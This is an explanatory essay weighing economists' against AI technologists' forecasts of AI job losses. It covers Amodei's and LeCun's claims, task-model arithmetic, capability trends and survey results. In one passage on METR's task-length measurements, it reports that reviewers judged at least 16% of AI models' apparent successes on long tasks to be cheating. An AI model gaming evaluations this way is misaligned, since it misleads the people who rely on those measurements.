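# Should economists or AI technologists be trusted on AI's effects on jobs?

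## LeCun's argument and the forecasts it answers

AI systems can now do some of the writing, programming and document analysis that companies used to give to office staff. Several prominent technologists, the people who build or run AI systems, expect heavy job losses within a few years, but many economists doubt it. Technologists know how these systems work, while labor economists study how hiring, wages and unemployment respond when ways of working change. The question of whom to trust became a dispute in 2026, when Yann LeCun, one of the best-known technologists, told the public not to listen to technologists about jobs, himself included.

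LeCun was attacking a forecast that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave in a May 2025 interview with Axios. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his view that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. "Wipe out half" is the reporters' paraphrase. Where he is quoted directly, Amodei describes a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs."

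In April 2026, LeCun replied on X to a six-month-old Fox News clip in which Amodei made much the same prediction about tech workers and junior lawyers, consultants and financiers. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and had been chief AI scientist at Meta. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*, he wrote that Amodei knew "absolutely nothing" about what technological revolutions do to the labor market. He said people should also ignore Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and LeCun himself, and should listen instead to five economists who specialize in the subject: Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee.

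### What it would mean for half the jobs to go

Suppose a junior paralegal has ten regular tasks, seven of which are reading contracts and drafting routine letters. If AI could do or speed up those seven, her job would have an exposure of 70%. That doesn't mean the job will disappear. The law firm might use AI to make her more productive instead of replacing her, which is called augmentation, and have her review three times as many contracts. Or it might give the contracts to the software and eliminate her job. That would be displacement, the loss of a job or task to a machine, whether or not she finds other work.

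How her job loss affects the official figures depends on what she does next. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or seeking work who have no job. If she starts at a court office the following Monday, the rate does not change. If she searches for months, it rises. If she gives up searching, she is no longer counted in that rate, and the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, falls instead. The graduate who would have been hired after her could also lose out, because in the Axios account employers stop creating new jobs and filling vacant ones before they replace anybody. A lot of entry-level jobs could therefore disappear with few dismissals.

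Some invented numbers illustrate the gap between the job losses and the unemployment rate in Amodei's forecast. Suppose a labor force of 100 people has 96 employed, ten of them in entry-level office jobs, and four unemployed. AI then eliminates five of the entry-level office jobs. If all five people find other work, unemployment stays at 4%. If three find work, one keeps looking and one gives up, five people out of a labor force of 99 are unemployed, or about 5%. If all five keep looking but find nothing, unemployment reaches 9%, which is still below the bottom of Amodei's range. Reaching 20% would take sixteen more unemployed people than the original four. That would require displacement well beyond entry-level jobs, or a slump in which other people lose their jobs because displaced workers spend less.

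So "half of entry-level office jobs" and "10–20% unemployment" are separate predictions, and the unemployment figure needs much more economics to support it. Anthropic's own policy staff seem to see the difference. Anthropic's economic policy framework from June (Anthropic, 2026) uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger for government action. It has one tier of policies for unemployment of about 5%, where the headline numbers look normal, and another for about 10%. It also advises governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income, since people can keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse.

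### LeCun's premises

LeCun has never laid his argument out formally. His posts, together with the interview in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, seem to rest on four claims:

1. What AI does to employment is an economic question.
2. Economists have studied what earlier technological revolutions did to work.
3. AI executives profit from talking up their products.
4. AI does not differ in kind from earlier technologies.

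(He also thinks the warnings do harm, because some high school students read them and become depressed. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, found no research on that effect. Even if LeCun is right about it, a frightening forecast can be accurate.)

It seems mostly right that the effect on jobs is an economic question. Whether a paralegal keeps her job depends on how many new clients turn up once contract review is cheap, and nobody can work that out from a model's test scores. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, discussed Amodei's forecast in a Business Insider interview that month, which MIT lists as *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning* (2026). Kashmir Reader's *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO’s ‘white-collar bloodbath’ prediction* (2026) stresses that displacement depends on how organizations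 adopt the technology, whether new jobs appear and how wages respond, which are questions for economists. But Acemoglu also thinks such forecasts may underestimate how complex many office roles are, and on that point both groups have relevant knowledge, since an economist may know better what a paralegal does all day and a technologist may know better which of those tasks next year's model will handle.

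"Absolutely nothing" is unfair to Amodei. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he goes through the standard story of farm machinery. Better plows made farmers more productive. Threshing machines took over part of the work and made the rest more valuable. Combine harvesters eventually took over nearly everything, and the workers moved to factories. He also rejects the "lump of labor" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. So he knows the mechanism, but knowing it is different from measuring it, which is the profession of the people on LeCun's list.

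A user on X quickly objected to the appeal to history, citing the economist Paul Krugman's old prediction that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine. LeCun replied, reasonably, that one laureate being wrong once does not make all economists wrong. A more serious problem is that past revolutions are a guide only if AI resembles them, so the appeal to history depends on the claim that AI is not different in kind from earlier technologies.

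Someone who took LeCun's advice and listened to Acemoglu and Autor would not necessarily come away as calm as he is. In an April interview carried by The Singju Post (2026), the two economists discuss how AI might disrupt white-collar work in particular, and recommend policies such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people forced into worse-paid jobs. Amodei recommends wage insurance too.

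LeCun and Amodei are partly talking about different time spans. LeCun reads history as showing that technology causes temporary shifts but "never causes long-term mass unemployment." Amodei's original forecast was about the next one to five years. Four years of 12% unemployment followed by a full recovery would be consistent with both.

### Whether AI differs in kind

LeCun told Axios that AI is just another set of tools for making people more efficient. His reasons were that current systems are "still not very good at reasoning" and will not lead to human-level AI for quite a while, and that new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains.

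The remark about reasoning is a claim about AI, so economists have no special authority on it under LeCun's own rule that people should defer to whoever studies the matter in question. AI scientists do, but they include Hinton and Bengio, and LeCun cannot settle his dispute with them by citing economists. The remark is also the part of his case that looks weakest in hindsight. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models that could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier were writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in mathematics, physics and law.

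Amodei's January essay gives four reasons, of unequal strength, for expecting AI to differ from earlier technologies. People usually quote speed, but he concedes that speed alone would only make the transition more painful and that labor markets could still recover afterwards. He also thinks AI is advancing from the level of weak performers toward that of strong ones, so it might displace people by general ability, which retraining does not easily change, rather than by occupation.

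Amodei's argument depends more on the breadth of AI's abilities. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so if a technology affected only one of these fields, its junior workers could move to the others. AI affects all of them at once, and Amodei expects it to be good at the new jobs that would normally appear afterwards as well. His remaining reason is that AI companies work to close the gaps in what their models can do. A machine that makes widgets may still need a person to load it, and if loading takes 1% of the old effort, that person can now make a hundred times as many widgets. But AI developers look for tasks a model cannot do, collect examples and train the next model on them. On this view, they would do the same with the paralegal's three remaining tasks.

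If the claims about AI's breadth and gap-filling hold up, AI is not "just another set of tools". Labor economists are not especially qualified to judge either claim. The effect on wages is a question for economists, though, and Amodei is outside his own field when he argues, for instance, that comparative advantage (the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything) may not protect human pay if AI is thousands of times more productive.

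The 15-year lag is a separate argument about diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and the economy after its invention. It does not depend on what kind of thing AI is. If the lag holds, LeCun is right about the next five years even if his other arguments fail. Amodei answers that his forecast window already allows for slow adoption, since he expects AI to be technically capable of most jobs before the window ends, and that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. The near-term disagreement is therefore largely about diffusion, on which economists have evidence, while the long-term one is much more about what AI will be able to do.

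### How the forecasts have moved

The remaining premise is about motives, and judging it requires knowing what the executives said and when.

Amodei's forecast has changed less than the headlines about it. In January 2026 he wrote that AI "could displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and some paragraphs later that it would leave them "disrupted," which is weaker, because a disrupted job may still exist. He added that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. On May 5 he appeared with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase and seemed to change his position. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill the whole job and makes them about ten times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist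 who noticed that efficient steam engines increased coal consumption. Cheaper legal work might likewise increase both the amount of legal work and the number of lawyers.

But Amodei uses the same arithmetic in his January essay to describe a stage that farming passed through before machines took over almost everything. He says there that he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same path to a good outcome. In May, too, he immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that the strain might cause a "big disruption."

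In June Amodei sounded alarming again. In his policy essay, he sees a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, which he says may be "an intrinsic property of the technology." The claim that job loss could be enduring goes further than anything in the 2025 forecast. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that he repeated the forecasts of 10–20% unemployment and the loss of half of entry-level jobs on ABC News. In a Bloomberg interview released on June 10, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he gives the 50% forecast and the 90% argument within seconds of each other.

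Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, says Amodei moderated his position in May and escalated again in June. But according to a photo caption in the same article, Amodei sat for the Bloomberg program on April 30, five days before the supposed moderation. It looks as though Amodei held both views all spring and reporters picked one or the other.

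Later coverage is no more consistent. In September, Jassem (2026) reported in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* that Anthropic had outlined three levels of disruption for the US job market. In November, Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* that Amodei said AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Three weeks later, Puri (2026) reported the figure as "some" of them within five years in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. News stories about Amodei often recycle old remarks (LeCun was answering an old clip), so these differences are weak evidence that he has changed his mind. The shifting deadline is more worrying. One to five years from May 2025 ends in May 2030, but the same forecast repeated in June 2026 runs to June 2031. If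 the period restarts with every interview, nobody will ever be able to show that the forecast was wrong.

Altman has retracted one of his forecasts. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero, and he proposed taxing companies and land to pay every adult citizen a share. He also backed a trial of basic income, regular cash payments with no conditions attached. In June 2025 he still said that a lot of jobs would go away, though he trusted people to find new things to do. But in May 2026 he told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he was "delighted to be wrong" in having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then.

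Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* that Altman changed his view partly because of a personal experience. He had let AI answer his email and Slack messages, then went back to answering them himself because he cared about dealing with people. One executive's experience with his own messages is weak evidence about the labor market. Altman also said that the risk he had warned of might still materialize, so he mostly withdrew his prediction of when it would happen.

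### Who gains from alarm

LeCun told Axios that AI chief executives have a "vested interest in propping up" the apparent power of what they sell. The suspicion is reasonable, because a claim that software can replace junior analysts is also a sales pitch to their employers. Amodei gave his 2025 warning after a day onstage promoting Claude's ability to write code, and CNN (2025) pointed out that he "is also a salesman."

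It is much less clear that someone selling AI would want to frighten people. Workers who fear for their jobs may demand taxes and regulation, which may put off investors. When Altman and Amodei became more reassuring in May 2026, both companies were reportedly preparing to offer shares to the public, at an estimated valuation of $1 trillion each, and Rogelberg's article links the change in tone to the planned offerings. Lichtenberg, writing that same month, thought Amodei had either learned something or found the "bloodbath" talk too damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. Since greed can explain both the alarm of 2025 and the reassurance of 2026, it doesn't help us judge whether either was justified.

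Amodei's conduct fits the cynical account only loosely. He repeated the alarming version in June, with the share offering still ahead. In 2025 he suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, which he said was obviously not in his economic interest, though it would cost the companies money only if it became law. In the Bloomberg interview, he answered the charge of "doom marketing" by saying that he discusses remedies every time and that three-second clips on social media make the warnings look like a stunt. In the June essay he also rejects the industry's talk of needing "better marketing," arguing that people worry about AI because its risks are real.

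All of this is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, but not that he is right. LeCun himself seems to have drifted toward the view that Amodei is sincere and mistaken. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 2026 interview about AI risk generally, in which LeCun called Amodei deluded and doom warnings bad marketing. Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own forecasts, and bad marketing would be an odd way to prop up a product. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the debate over AI reasoning, a subject on which, unlike jobs, he does not disqualify himself. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building systems meant to overcome the reasoning limits he sees in everyone else's.

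The biggest weakness of the argument from incentives is that people with money in AI disagree with one another. Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, says AI will not affect the number of jobs. He calls the idea of losing half of all jobs "ridiculous" and accuses the executives who spread it of having a "God complex" and of confusing jobs with tasks. The distinction between jobs and tasks is a good one, but Amodei's forecast concerned half of entry-level office jobs, a much smaller number. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, that regulation would keep AI out of large parts of the economy, such as health care and education.

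In the same week as Altman's retraction, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labor "at very large scale," according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has said that AI will be able to automate most white-collar work within 18 months. Suleyman and Huang could both be right, because Suleyman is predicting what AI will be able to do by a certain date, while Huang is predicting how many people employers will still want once AI can do the work.

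## How economists and technologists reach different forecasts

Economists and technologists divide the problem much as Huang and Suleyman do. Labor economists usually take AI's abilities as given and work out how employers, customers and workers will respond to them, while technologists usually forecast the abilities and assume the response. Much of the gap between their forecasts comes from these assumptions.

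### The task model

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks and look at whether a person or a machine can do each one more cheaply. In the version Acemoglu developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo, machines take over some tasks, so the same amount of work needs fewer people. Costs then fall and customers buy more, which creates extra work in the tasks machines cannot do. New tasks also appear, and these can add many jobs over time. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

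Take the paralegal's law firm again. Suppose AI doubles the number of contracts each paralegal can review in a day, and competition forces law firms to pass on the whole saving, so the price of a review halves. If clients ordered no more reviews than before, the firms would need half as many paralegals. But clients will order more at the lower price. How many more depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Halving the price multiplies the number of reviews by 2^*e*. Each review takes half the labor it used to, so employment changes by a factor of

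2^*e* × ½ = 2^(*e* − 1)

If *e* is 0.5, clients order about 41% more reviews and employment falls by about 29%. If *e* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and employment does not change. If *e* is 1.5, clients order almost three times as many reviews and employment rises by about 41%. Amodei's argument in May resembled the Jevons paradox, which is the case where *e* is above 1. The AI is equally good in all three cases, so the firm could not find out which one it is in by testing the model.

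Tawil gives examples in which demand hardly responds. If a supermarket replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant, productivity rises, but the kiosks don't create enough new work for the displaced cashiers. After the mechanized loom spread in the early nineteenth century, wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply.

The formula works only while each review still needs some human labor. Once AI software does the whole review, clients can order ten times as many without the firm hiring anyone, and the paralegals' jobs depend on new tasks appearing elsewhere.

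### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 Acemoglu used the task model to estimate AI's effect on the American economy. His paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, puts the cumulative gain in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined amount of labor and capital used) at no more than 0.66% over ten years.

Acemoglu's estimate uses a result called Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that he gets the share of affected tasks from two other studies. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and companies could profitably automate about 23% of those within the ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that share by an average saving of about 14.4% gives his estimate.

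The table repeats his calculation and then raises the first two inputs to invented values, leaving the cost saving alone.

| | Tasks exposed | Of those, profitable to automate in ten years | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| More exposure | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| More exposure, cheaper AI | 50% | 80% | 14.4% | 5.8% |

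The bottom figure is almost nine times the top one, although every row uses the same economic theory. The rows differ in how much AI can do and how cheaply, and an economist has to rely on somebody's view of the technology for those inputs. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so the bottom row illustrates how sensitive the result is to the inputs and isn't a forecast.

Economists also disagree about the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel released the same year. The two papers used the same formula but reached very different conclusions because their assumptions differed. Acemoglu and Aghion are both on LeCun's list of people to trust. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) reran Acemoglu's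 framework and counted a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A stricter or looser definition would have changed the answer.

Acemoglu's inputs are old by the standards of the field. The exposure figure comes from a 2023 study that rated tasks against GPT-4, and the 23% comes from research on computer vision, not on language models. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) simulates a worker using a chatbot for each of the nearly 19,000 tasks in the US government's catalogue of occupations. It estimates that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. That number can't be used directly in Acemoglu's formula, because it is a share of occupations, not of GDP, but it suggests that his 20% exposure figure is now low.

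*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a different objection, that Acemoglu's paper sets out to assess AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could have one. Acemoglu counts the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply. If AI mainly raises output by speeding up scientific research or making new products possible, adding up savings on today's tasks will miss those gains.

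People also cite the estimate in arguments about jobs, though it does not measure effects on jobs. A small productivity gain can come with a lot of displacement. If software does the paralegal's contract work for 1% less than she costs, she loses the work even though the economy gains almost nothing.

In a July 2026 essay, which appeared in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026), Acemoglu also forecasts that AI may be able to fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He argues that AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs, and that organizations have to change a great deal before they benefit from a new technology. As an example, he cites the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95% accuracy in 1997. Consumers still got little from speech recognition for the next twenty years because of corporate takeovers,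 badly chosen markets and compatibility problems.

The new figure is so close to the 4.6% of tasks in the 2024 paper that it may be the same number. If so, Acemoglu's forecast has not changed in two years, even though the models have improved. He does not deny that they have. In an October exchange collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he wrote that there is "no doubt that current AI models have impressive capabilities," but suspected that AI companies were building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence.

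### Expert tasks and routine tasks

Acemoglu's formula averages over all the affected tasks, but Autor thinks it matters which tasks a worker loses. In *Expertise* (2025), he and Neil Thompson argue that automation makes a job more valuable when it removes the routine tasks and leaves those that need training, and less valuable when it removes the expert tasks.

Autor and Thompson contrast accounting clerks with inventory clerks, both of whom lost tasks to computers. Software took over routine bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with problems that needed more judgment. Their pay rose, but fewer people could do the job, and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, so their pay fell while their numbers grew. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across four decades of American data.

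AI could therefore affect two paralegals with an exposure of 70% in opposite ways. If AI drafts the form letters and one paralegal still judges which clauses are dangerous, she will probably earn more in a profession that employs fewer people. If AI finds the dangerous clauses and the other still uploads files and telephones clients, more people will be able to do her job and it will pay less. "Good for workers" is ambiguous in both cases, since pay and the number of jobs move in opposite directions.

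Tawil describes Autor as a conditional optimist about AI and work, who sees large-scale job creation as possible but not the default outcome. Autor's evidence comes from technologies that took over part of a job and left the rest to people. It offers much less guidance about an AI that can also do the rest, such as one that finds the dangerous clauses in a contract as well as drafting the letters.

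### Extending the trend

Technologists pay less attention to the current mix of tasks because they expect it to be out of date soon. They usually measure how fast AI is improving and project the trend forward. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out how long a task could take a person before a model failed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continued, AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks within a decade.

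A forecast that extends an exponential trend can tolerate large measurement errors. If the tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work by a factor of ten, making up the difference would take about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the old pace. The predicted capabilities would still arrive, but about two years later than forecast.

Growth has also sped up. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR now puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, or roughly sevenfold growth a year instead of threefold. One forecaster, starting from a model that managed five-hour tasks, guessed that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the forecaster admitted that this was too low.

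Reliability matters because a paralegal who succeeded only half the time would be fired. Metavert describes models that probably complete tasks of 16 hours or more half the time, but only three-to-four-hour tasks 80% of the time. This gap is holding steady, and at the current pace models reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about nine months after they reach 50%. The step from 80% to 99% may take longer. Cheating is a more awkward problem. METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so the results on the longest tasks are somewhat inflated.

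It is also unclear whether progress in software carries over to other office work. Wan and colleagues cite research showing that mathematics and coding take up about 40% of the effort in AI benchmarks, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of American jobs. OpenAI tried to widen the evidence with GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that took experienced professionals seven hours on average. Tawil reports that on a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. This is strong evidence about well-defined assignments in those 44 occupations, but they make up under 5% of US occupations.

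None of these results is about employment. To get from capability to job losses, technologists need two more premises, which Tawil sets out: employers will quickly prefer AI to people, and new jobs will not appear fast enough to replace those lost. The case for quick substitution is mostly about incentives. AI works around the clock, needs no health insurance and often costs less than a person. Some top lawyers bill more than $1,000 an hour, which gives clients a strong reason to look for something cheaper. Companies built around AI from the start may also force older competitors to adopt it. These arguments are sensible, but they are economic, and technologists have no trend line comparable to METR's to support them.

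### What AI can do and who uses it

Data from late 2026 illustrate the difference between the two methods. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, finished research tasks without human help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

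Some of that rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed between the two dates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves models to users. An average of 46% could therefore mean that AI does nearly all of one person's job and very little of another's.

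Most US businesses do not use AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cites Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0% of US establishments use AI, up 0.4 percentage points, and that 28.2% expect to use it within six months. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

The two sets of figures measure different things, so they can't be subtracted from each other. A business can count as an AI user if one person in accounting asks a chatbot for help, and an average over establishments gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Still, the contrast supports the economists' view that an ability can exist for a long time before most employers use it. Wan and colleagues found something similar at the level of tasks. For 79% of the tasks on which they predicted substantial time savings, people made little use of Anthropic's Claude. They blame mainly privacy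 rules and companies' closed internal systems, which a more intelligent model would not remove by itself. (People may of course be using other companies' models for those tasks.)

Technologists can find support in the same data. Adoption is 2.3 points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that active users of OpenAI's Codex agent increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses it, including the lawyers. But OpenAI's staff get the tools first, know how they work and have an employer that wants the tools to succeed, so we can still only guess how quickly an ordinary insurance company will follow.

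### Forecasters who cross professional lines

A forecaster's profession doesn't determine the forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, are computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which had far-reaching effects, but over decades. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt them, each of which has its own speed limit. When electricity arrived, for example, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners had rearranged the whole factory around many small motors, which took a generation of managers and workers.

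On this view, a law firm that buys an AI subscription has changed its tools but not yet reorganized its work. It still has to decide who checks the output, who is liable for mistakes and what to charge when a review takes four minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing part of their work directing and supervising AI. The weakest point in their argument may be the comparison with electricity, because offices already have the wiring and computers that AI needs, and AI can help with its own installation.

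The economist Anton Korinek takes the opposite view. Tawil quotes him as saying that if the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) succeeds, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution." AGI here means AI that can do every task a person can, including any new tasks that arise in the economy. In the task model, workers recovered from past automation because new tasks needed people, and this assumption removes that need.

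In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, people keep moving to those tasks and wages may rise forever. If human ability has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation displaces workers faster than new investment can employ them. So an economist using ordinary economic tools can reach either LeCun's forecast or one worse than Amodei's, depending on how capable they assume AI can become.

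Writers at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, have made similar arguments, as have writers at Mechanize, a startup whose founders came from Epoch AI. Mechanize's essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) argues that AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that helps them, because replacing them fully will be more productive. Mechanize sells tools for training AI to do office work, so it has an interest in this being true.

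The usual reply is comparative advantage, the idea that it makes sense to use AI where its lead over people is greatest and leave the rest of the work to people. Matthew Barnett, later a founder of Mechanize, accepted this in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, but argued that comparative advantage guarantees people useful work without guaranteeing any particular wage.

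Suppose an AI system earns $500 an hour analyzing contracts and could do an hour of a receptionist's work in six minutes. Using those six minutes to greet clients would cost the firm $50 in lost contract work, so it is better off paying a person up to $50 an hour to greet them. Now suppose companies build so many data centers that an hour of AI time is worth only $2. Six minutes then costs 20 cents, and the firm has no financial reason to pay the receptionist more than 20 cents an hour. She is still relatively better at greeting clients than at analyzing contracts, but she can keep the job only if she accepts that wage.

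Her wage therefore depends on AI capacity staying scarce, or on clients being willing to pay extra for a human. Cheap AI would make many goods cheaper, so 20 cents would buy more than it does today. But it would not lower land prices much, and she would still have to pay for housing. People who own shares in the data centers, meanwhile, could do very well.

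## What surveys show about where the two groups disagree

Economists and technologists who appear in the news tend to have striking forecasts, so they are a poor guide to what most of their colleagues think. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only 27 of the AI experts were technologists, mostly researchers and engineers at AI companies. The other 25 studied AI policy at think tanks and similar organizations.

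Respondents first forecast the American economy based on their own beliefs about AI and the rest of the world, then forecast it again under each of three assumptions about what AI will be able to do by 2030. Under slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. Under rapid progress, AI outperforms every paralegal, clerical worker, customer service agent and freelance programmer, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios specify only what AI can do, so a law firm in the rapid scenario might still employ paralegals.

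These economists expected about as much of the technology as the AI experts did, so their doubts about job losses don't seem to come from underestimating it. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. They gave at least moderate progress a 61% chance, and the AI experts gave it 62%.

Their overall economic forecasts were close too. The table gives the median answers for 2050.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
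|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual economic growth, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labor force participation, overall forecast | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Labor force participation, rapid progress | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and much of the expected decline comes from an aging population. In the overall forecast, the AI experts expected more people to be in the labor force than the economists did.

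In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the two groups disagreed more about growth and income than about labor force participation. AI experts expected much faster economic growth than economists did, but a lower median household income ($95,000 versus $100,000). They also expected workers to receive a smaller share of national output (40% versus 45%). Workers received about 55% in 2025.

### Amodei's range and the economists' 6%

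Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years is far above the median forecasts of both economists and AI experts. Under rapid progress, economists expected 6% unemployment in 2030, one point more than in their overall forecast and less than the US had in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. For 2050, also under rapid progress, economists expected 6%, while AI experts expected 8%.

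Part of the gap arises because the unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. For 2030, economists expected labor force participation of 61.5% under slow progress and about 59.3% under rapid progress, a difference of 2.2 people per 100 adults. Under rapid progress, they expected 6% of the labor force to be unemployed, or about 3.6 people per 100 adults. If the other 2.2 had kept looking for work, 5.8 people out of 61.5 would be unemployed, or roughly 9%, just below the bottom of Amodei's range. Some of them would have retired or gone back to college by choice, so 9% overstates the hardship, though the 6% rate probably leaves some of it out.

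Karger and colleagues do a similar calculation for 2050. Economists' forecasts of labor force participation under slow and rapid AI progress differ by 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of today's 270 million adults. Karger and colleagues round this down to 10 million lost jobs. The economists therefore expected rapid AI progress to push millions of people out of the labor force, even though their unemployment forecast looks unremarkable.

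Office jobs made up 20.4% of the labor force in 2025. Under rapid AI progress, economists expected the share to still be 20–21% in 2050, while AI experts expected 18% and superforecasters 16%. The survey did not ask about entry-level office jobs, the subject of Amodei's forecast. The closest question was about unemployment among people aged 20 to 24, which economists expected to be 11% in 2030 under rapid progress and 9% under slow progress.

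The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists the reasons economists gave for expecting so little change. They cited shortages of chips and energy, trade wars, an aging population, and the decades it took for electricity and personal computers to raise productivity. Most of these are reasons a capable AI might not change the economy quickly, and have little to do with whether such an AI will exist.

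### Disagreement about AI or about economics

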